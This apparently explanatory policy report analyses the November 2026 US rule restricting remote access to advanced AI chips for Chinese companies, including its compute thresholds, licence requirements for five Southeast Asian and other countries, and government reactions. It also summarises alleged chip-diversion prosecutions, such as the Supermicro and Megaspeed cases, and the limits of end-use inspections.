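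Nvidia also argues that export controls have given the Chinese market to foreign competitors. On this view, renting keeps Chinese developers accustomed to US chips and reduces demand for Chinese ones. After BIS restricted renting, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that losing remote access would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026). Lau's interest in discouraging the restrictions could explain his claim about domestic alternatives, but it does less to explain his admission of short-term harm.

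The two sides are largely comparing renting with different alternatives. For the United States, a Chinese company that rents 36,000 chips in Malaysia is clearly less of a problem than one that owns them in China, but more of a problem than one that has no Blackwell chips at all. Refusing the rental is worthwhile only if the company cannot get similar computing power by smuggling chips, buying H200s under licence or using Chinese-made chips.

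### How renting became a target

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the accusation is true, the rental was unlawful, because the 2009 opinion does not cover the use of illegally exported chips.

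A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began compiling one list of countries where black markets moved Nvidia chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was generally legal. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved its own draft rules, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears of diversion.

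Part of the difficulty was that Congress had built BIS's legal authority around the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS itself had twice declared that cloud computing involved no such movement. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by August. Reuters reported that by November 12, Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before new restrictions arrived.

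BIS issued its rule four days later without waiting for the Senate. Nobody disputed its authority over the chips themselves, so it required companies to get a licence to supply them to data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

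## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The requirement is in § 744.24, a new section of the EAR.

The rule took effect before the public could comment on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior consultation on the 132-page rule. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then amend it.

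### When a data centre needs a licence

The duty applies to any company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips with "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time. The headquarters test determines which customers count as Chinese, or as belonging to Macau or another D:5 country. The volume is significant when these customers have access to chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS wrote that the restrictions cover data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes them as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

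The limit also covers indirect access. If the Malaysian cloud company rents 800 H200s to a Singaporean reseller that passes them on to a developer in Beijing, the cloud company is over the limit. BIS also included computing power provided "for" a Chinese company, which could cover a Japanese contractor that trains a model on that company's behalf.

BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This goes further than the licence duty, which depends on where the headquarters is. A Singaporean customer with a large Chinese minority shareholder might not count towards the threshold, but the operator still has to find out about the shareholder.

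Suppliers also cannot use the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which normally free a foreign-made product from US control if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because the rule still applies to a covered US chip after a foreign manufacturer has built it into another product.

BIS reviews applications to rent chips to Chinese companies case by case, but applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants to own chips abroad. A Malaysian operator that wants to rent 1,000 servers to a Chinese company in Johor therefore has a better chance of getting a licence than a supplier that wants to sell that company the same servers. BIS evidently considers renting less risky than ownership, but still risky enough to regulate.

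The rule appears not to cover data centres in the United States. A supplier that installs servers in Virginia is not exporting or reexporting them, nor is it making an in-country transfer, which under the EAR takes place within a foreign country. A Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 chips there without § 744.24 applying, although US officials would find it much easier to inspect the site and question the operator than they would abroad.

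### What 12 million TPP can do

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The H200 has the same processing speed, so the Malaysian cloud company could rent about 38% of its 2,000 H200s to Chinese companies before § 744.24 applied. That is less than the 49% share that Nvidia reportedly allows its partners.

If 760 H100s run for 90 days at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations:

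760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

3.0 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

With the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, a Chinese customer reaches the threshold at 333 chips, or fewer than five racks of 72. These chips would also perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The B300 is much faster than the B200 on 4-bit numbers but not on 16-bit ones, and BIS uses whichever precision gives the highest TPP. At roughly 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, the B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so 222 chips reach the threshold. Those 222 chips would do about two-thirds as much 16-bit work as the 333 B200s.

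These amounts are far smaller than those used in recent frontier training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. A cluster at the threshold would need more than 50 years to perform that many operations, and more than ten years to reach the Diffusion Rule's figure of 10²⁶.

A cluster at the threshold could train smaller models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its late-2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so V3 required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster could perform that many in just over four months. A Chinese developer could also use the cluster to run experiments or adapt an existing model.

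BIS set the threshold with both training and running advanced models in mind, but the threshold constrains running them much less than training them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the same chips ran a model of V3's size at 10% of their rated speed, they could produce about a million tokens a second, enough for nearly nine million people each using 10,000 tokens a day.

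TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 1,500 H200s for a week exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 750 for a year does not, even though it gets 26 times as much computing.

### How the rule treats smaller amounts at several sites

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H200s at each of ten data centres. Each site provides about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so none needs a licence under § 744.24. But the company's 7,000 chips together provide more than nine times the threshold.

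BIS counts sites together only if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster says the term covers sites that pool computing power, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. The connection can be purely digital. An operator that runs three buildings in Johor as one cloud must therefore count them together. It is less clear what happens if ten unrelated operators serve one customer that connects the sites with its own software. The sites might be linked, but the operators might not know it, and a supplier that has no way of knowing about the link does not have "knowledge".

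Splitting a cluster between cities makes it harder to train a single model, because the chips must exchange results constantly and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Even if all 7,000 H200s worked together as efficiently as in a single data centre, they would need about 14 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Running finished models, testing ideas and generating training data are much easier to divide among sites.

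Splitting chips among unlinked sites is a practical way around the rule for a start-up, but hardly for a company that wants to compete at the frontier with rented chips. INF Tech could have spread its 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta over seven such sites and stayed below the threshold at each. ByteDance would need more than 100 sites for the 36,000 B200s it planned to use in Malaysia.

When several Chinese customers share one site, it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together, because BIS refers in one passage to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If 20 customers rent 100 H200s each, none comes near the threshold alone, but together they have more than 31 million TPP. A cautious operator would add up the computing power used by all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating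 the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and how to add up computing power as key issues for public comments.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows each user. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on recommendations.

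However, the same chips can run a video recommender and later train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers usually cannot see which its customer is doing. It can ask for a written statement and watch for load patterns typical of a long training run, but training a large recommender also keeps many chips busy for long periods. The exemption therefore relies heavily on the customer's honesty.

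If the customer switches to a use that is not exempt, the change can require a licence. Operators that want to rely on the exemption would be wise to put these workloads on separate servers and forbid other uses by contract, so that they have evidence to show BIS if it asks.

### Later changes and existing customers

A company can also need a licence long after the chips arrive. Suppose the Malaysian cloud company installs its servers in January to serve local banks, and in June a Shanghai developer asks to rent 800 H200s. The company would need a licence before accepting, even though no server moves, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get the licence. The original supplier is probably not liable if it had no reason to expect the change.

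Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, BIS wrote, they will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because BIS threatens to restrict what the operator can receive later, instead of stating plainly that the existing service is a violation. An operator that already has all the chips it needs may take the threat less seriously than one that plans to expand.

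BIS gave shipments already on their way a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. Morrison Foerster also asks how the 90-day deadline interacts with the recommender exemption. BIS mentions the exemption immediately after the deadline in its introduction to the rule, which suggests that existing recommender services are exempt, but an operator with thousands of chips at stake would want firmer confirmation.

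### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS justified it by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

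The rule excludes chips for companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided that the supplier reports the transactions, which Stan says it must do monthly. The exclusion does not cover § 744.24, so Amazon could receive chips in Johor without a licence unless its supplier knew that they would serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

| Company receiving the chips | Chinese customers below the threshold | Chinese customers above the threshold |
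|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Licence required | Licence required on both grounds |
| US operator in Malaysia | No licence, but reports required | Licence required |
| Japanese operator in Japan | No licence | Licence required |
| Chinese-owned operator in Malaysia or Japan | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

A third part of the rule affects chip designers. Contract chip factories must presume that certain advanced processors are 3A090.a chips for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. BIS now gives designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A Singaporean start-up may therefore find it harder to have its own processor made in Taiwan, even if the chip is not meant for AI.

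### How the rule changes the choice of partner

A Malaysian bank that needs computing power soon now has a good reason to rent it from US cloud companies, which can install servers in Malaysia without waiting for a licence. Local landlords can still benefit by leasing buildings to them. Local cloud companies lose the most, because their US competitors can deliver sooner.

A local company can adapt by applying for licences, reselling computing power from a US operator's servers, or building in a country that is not on the list. It can also sell a majority stake to an American company, much as BIS has pushed G42 to do, but this is enough only if the buyer counts as the ultimate parent. Each option makes the company more dependent on the United States, and moving to another country is risky because the commerce secretary can add that country to the list.

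For Chinese customers, the same threshold applies in every foreign country, so Tencent would gain nothing under § 744.24 by moving a large cluster from Osaka to Bangkok. Below the threshold, operators in Japan have an advantage over those in Thailand because they can still buy new chips without a destination licence. The rule may thus move small rentals out of the five countries without reducing the total number of such rentals.

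### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS calls § 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls" and wrote that exporting advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" embargoed countries already required a licence. If "for" covers only chips that the Chinese company itself receives, this restates the headquarters test. If it also covers chips that someone else buys to rent to a Chinese company, the supplier of INF's chips in Jakarta would already have needed a licence.

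According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Wiley holds that US export controls had not barred such access, which contradicts a broad reading of those assertions. In its alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley adds that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not entirely reverse it.

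If suppliers needed licences for those servers, General Prohibition 10 could restrict what operators and their lenders can now do with the servers. If the deals were lawful, operators only have to comply with the new rule.

The operators have the better argument for ordinary commercial rentals. BIS had told companies in writing that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR. When it warned about Chinese customers in May 2025, it limited the licence requirement to models with weapons or military-intelligence uses. That limit would make little sense if every large rental already required a licence. BIS's best reply is that its opinions covered the service, not the sale of the chips. A supplier that found the Chinese customer before it found the operator, as Aivres reportedly did with INF, knew whom the chips were for. A court or BIS might treat such a sale more strictly than the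 rental of servers that an operator already had.

### The statement about who wrote the rule

BIS stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, had ordered and written the rule. Agencies often consult each other on export rules but rarely disclaim authorship. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

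BIS did not explain why it included the statement. It may have wanted to show that the policy had support across the government, or to distance itself from decisions it disagreed with. While the Commerce Department was still finalising the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department push back on criticism. If the department wanted credit for being tough on China, it is odd that it publicly assigned the work to others.

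The statement could make the rule harder to apply, though no less binding. BIS officials will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre and which existing services can continue. If other agencies chose the wording, companies may wait longer for answers or receive answers that the White House later overrules.

### Reactions to the rule

Malaysia has been the most conciliatory about complying with the rules, though also the most openly confused about their terms. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on November 18 to follow the US rules. He said the rules would give investors "clear direction", but that he would also ask Washington to clarify the licensing process and the treatment of services to third parties. Malaysia planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects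 of the requirements once it had them. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, so uncertainty alone could be expensive. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) also reported calls for guidance and support for companies.

On December 1, Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for such chips to leave the country, but it evidently had no complete record of those coming in. The new US licence applications should help fill that gap for future shipments, if Washington shares them.

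The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but not similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. The licence duties in the November rule mainly concern chips going to data centres, so Anwar may have been describing another part of the trade talks. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reported that on December 6 he called the chip restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now.

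Singapore moved quickly to seek easier terms. Two ministries said they were talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use the chips and promised firm action against those that evade the controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He also called US claims about excess capacity in Singapore "misguided and wrong", The Straits Times reported.

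By November 18, Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). This could lead to a list of approved companies like the one for the UAE, but the agreement itself does not exempt anyone from needing a licence.

BIS gave governments a reason to cooperate. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the EAR. It could also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. US import restrictions on semiconductors from Malaysia could cost the country far more than losing some data-centre customers.

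Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the crackdown could "snuff out the region's data centre boom". That seems too strong for projects with US tenants, which can still receive chips without a licence. It is more plausible for local operators that had planned around one large Chinese customer. In China, Tencent's Martin Lau also expected short-term harm.

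### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, still appears to be pending in the Senate. It would add remote access to the exports, reexports and transfers that BIS already controls.

The difference matters most for servers that a data centre installed before the rule and still uses for the same Chinese customer. The operator is not exporting anything or changing the use, so BIS has little basis for requiring a licence. This may be why BIS threatened such operators with future restrictions instead of an ordinary penalty. Under the bill, BIS could regulate the continuing service directly. It could probably also regulate Chinese customers' use of data centres in the United States.

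The rule makes the bill less urgent, since BIS has now restricted the largest rentals without it. But a future administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one abandoned the Diffusion Rule. A statute would give BIS firmer authority, though it would not oblige BIS to use it. A licence requirement for cloud services, whether set by rule or statute, does little to stop a buyer that reports its servers as being in Malaysia but ships them to China.

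## How chips have been diverted through apparently legitimate buyers

Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged people over schemes to get AI servers from well-known manufacturers by hiding who would use them. The largest cases have not reached trial and only a few defendants have pleaded guilty, so most of the detail comes from allegations in indictments.

### The Supermicro case

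In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over servers that a company in Southeast Asia had bought for about $2.5 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Wally Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the servers' American manufacturer. Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The department did not name the manufacturer, but the Associated Press identified it as Supermicro.

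Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang directed executives of the Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1. Company-1 then allegedly used a logistics firm to repackage them and ship them to China without a licence.

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers under the alleged scheme in 2024 and 2025. The department has not published the number of servers, but at $300,000 to $500,000 each, it would be between 5,000 and 8,300. The department has not said that all of them reached China. Its most specific claim is that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

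Supermicro's compliance team checked the buyer, but the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave it false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. When Supermicro audited the company in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working copies of the servers. Some of the copies were in the warehouse again later for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. Prosecutors have not said whether the inspectors were deceived, or what first alerted investigators.

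If the charges are true, Supermicro's compliance team was at an unusual disadvantage because a member of the company's own board was helping the buyer answer the team's questions. Most smugglers have to guess what a supplier will ask for. Supermicro said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the defendants had acted against its policies.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is still a fugitive. In August, Taiwan separately indicted nine people over forged documents that allegedly covered up illegal server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (Slashdot, 2026),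 which quotes an Ars Technica report.

### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have charged the suspects with fraud against the suppliers. The suspects allegedly made false statements to Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money* (2026). The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that police began investigating after an anonymous tip. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about US$390 million that month, long before they brought most of the charges.

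The suppliers sent Dell and Supermicro servers to companies in Singapore, which exported them to Malaysia. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes the servers as "possibly" containing Nvidia's AI chips. Shanmugam said in 2025 that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

Prosecutors charged the first three suspects, Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming, in February 2025 and a fourth, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July, they charged four companies and added fraud and money-laundering charges against the individuals, and the authorities seized S$56 million in assets. Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). None of the four suspects had entered a plea by the start of July.

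On November 13, a fifth suspect, Shi Bingzhe, was handed 41 charges. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) links the charges to 917 servers. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Shi was a key officer of two companies and allegedly consented to their offences.

Prosecutors can win this case without showing that any server reached China, because the offence is lying to the manufacturers to persuade them to sell. A conviction would therefore prove that the end-user statements were false, but might not show where the servers are now.

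### Operation Gatekeeper and other American resellers

Some of the alleged schemes started with a small reseller in the United States. A manufacturer needs no export licence to sell to an American company, so it has less reason to ask where the goods will end up.

The best-established findings come from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department announced the pleas in December and said it had seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The department said Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

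Hsu's group used false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Money from China helped pay for the goods. The department also accused two other businessmen of taking part in the wider network. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California reseller called EarthMade Computer. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses Lui of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with documents naming acceptable end users. In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million.

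According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. BIS warns suppliers about freight forwarders that appear as the final recipient of large orders, and a forwarder that pays for the goods should worry them just as much. But the payments went to EarthMade, so its suppliers would not normally have seen them. The charges against Lui are still allegations.

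### Megaspeed's purchases and owners

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that it had split off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, and that it supplied data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. In *Nvidia*, a commentary hostile to the chipmaker, Dubitsky (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records that traced at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

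That many chips would need at least 170 megawatts of power, not counting cooling, if they draw as much as H200s do. Anyone with access to the power contracts of Megaspeed's data centres could therefore check whether the company could run everything it had imported.

Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed does have financial ties to China. Dubitsky cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba's Singapore arm lent money to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. The loan did not make Speedmatrix Chinese under the headquarters test, because a lender is not a parent company. But if Speedmatrix had failed to repay, Alibaba could have claimed a business whose main assets were chips that Alibaba could not have bought itself.

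It is also unclear who controlled Megaspeed. Alice Huang led the company until 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" there as she claimed. But according to the Associated Press, a US indictment from December 2026 refers several times to an unnamed "Owner-1" who appears to match her description. The indictment does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

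### What the authorities suspect

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited it in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. In November 2026, the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

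On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion to China (Stanciuc (2026), *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm at the centre of the Nvidia*). With the Affiliates Rule suspended, the department had to name each affiliate it wanted to restrict. The next day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country would continue its own investigation (AsiaOne (2026), *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*).

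On December 8, US prosecutors announced a superseding indictment that connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case and added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao, who is a fugitive, allegedly paid for servers and used his own companies to hide the real buyers. One of these companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

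Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives a fuller summary of the indictment. Supermicro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Supermicro's compliance checks had kept Megaspeed from becoming a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Sun has since pleaded guilty, so Sun's testimony about this exchange could be important at Liaw's trial.

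Supermicro had already said in November that Megaspeed was "never" its customer, according to *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its* (Gerut, 2026). It also rejected a complaint from Singapore's authorities that its cooperation had been "limited". Its statement about Megaspeed and every allegation in the indictment could all be true, because the compliance team refused the customer, which allegedly found somebody else to place the order.

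### What Nvidia's checks found and how Megaspeed replied

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's checks in an interview on October 29, 2026, saying it had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the Nvidia chips there (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026)). Five weeks later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off because Megaspeed would not open some boxes (Forlini, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (2026)). These statements are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia later saw inside the boxes or counted them unopened.

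Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. At the same hearing, he conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Nvidia's count could be accurate without including the servers that prosecutors say Shao ordered through other companies and sent to China. Those servers would never have been in Megaspeed's data centres, so an inspector there would have had no reason to look for them. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that Huang made a similar point in Nvidia's defence, telling senators that the leaks probably came from its "customer's customer's customer".

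Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, takes export control* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. Megaspeed is also investigating its own export practices and says it welcomes appropriate scrutiny, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A census could show whether the chips Speedmatrix imported are still in place, but it would be more credible if the US or Singaporean government chose the inspectors.

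Conflicts of interest can also weaken checks on buyers. A chief executive who has a close personal relationship with someone at a customer company has a reason to hope that the customer passes its checks, and employees may hesitate to report that it has failed.

However, nobody has shown that Huang interfered with the checks or knew of any diversion, and Nvidia did stop selling to Megaspeed. The December indictment does not accuse him or Nvidia, and the attorney general has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. The letters could show what the department told Nvidia about Megaspeed and when, which would matter if anyone tried to prove that Nvidia had "knowledge" of a violation.

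Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself, and no court has found that it diverted chips. It is not publicly known how many of its 136,000 chips, if any, left the data centres it declared. Chinese companies may have used some of the chips remotely, which was generally lawful at the time.

### Where the checks broke down

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China Through*, finds that the chips in four US prosecutions were bought legally from American suppliers and diverted further down the supply chain. The $974 million in the title appears to include only $510 million for the Supermicro case, not the full $2.5 billion. The cases include an alleged front company in Tampa called Janford Realtor, whose name suggests a real estate business and might have led a supplier to question why it needed AI chips.

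Megaspeed was much harder to judge because it had real data centres and was an official Nvidia partner. Its short history proved little, but it was unusual for a company to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips within about two years of its creation. A supplier that asked for the loan agreements behind those purchases might have learned about Alibaba early on.

Refusing a suspicious customer does little if other suppliers will still sell to it. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported a further $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, though some of these may already have been in other companies' stock or in transit by then. Nvidia's no-sell list did not stop distributors and server makers from reselling chips they had bought, and the US government took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Until then, a supplier that checked only the official lists would have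 found no restriction on Megaspeed.

End-user statements were part of the alleged deception in most of these cases. They did little to stop it, but they are more useful to prosecutors afterwards. The Singapore case is based on such statements, and the false documents in the Supermicro case could help show that the defendants acted deliberately.

Sales pressure also weakened the checks. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to gain an early share of the market. Senior salespeople can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars from one buyer, revenue the company loses if a compliance officer blocks the order. A supplier's checks therefore depend on its compliance team having the power to overrule people like Liaw.

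Physical inspections should have caught what the paperwork missed, but an inspector who only counts servers and checks their labels against a list won't learn whether they work. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions one inspection that involved 2,107 servers. In the Supermicro case, all the real servers had allegedly gone to China before dummies replaced them. If so, switching on any one machine would have exposed the scheme.

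Keeping the servers in boxes was itself a warning sign, because a cloud company earns nothing from servers in storage and AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out. Company-1 allegedly still had thousands of supposedly new servers in a warehouse in August 2025, at least three months after some of the largest shipments. A delayed data centre could have explained this, but an honest buyer could then have shown the inspectors the building site.

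## Inspections, location checks and enforcement

After chips are delivered, a supplier or government may want to know where they are, who is using them and for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check that could be working within about a year. Six of them cover only the chips' location.

### BIS end-use checks

BIS's main tool is the end-use check, in which a US official visits a foreign buyer. A pre-licence check, done before shipment, tests whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification tests whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as permitted.

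The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers the controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how BIS checks companies. Analysts search shipping and licensing records for risky transactions and notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer then visits. The officer recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of a violation) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check). If the rating is unfavourable or unverified, BIS is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list.

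Advance notice helps officers get into the building, but it also gives a dishonest buyer time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who shows them around and make sure the equipment works.

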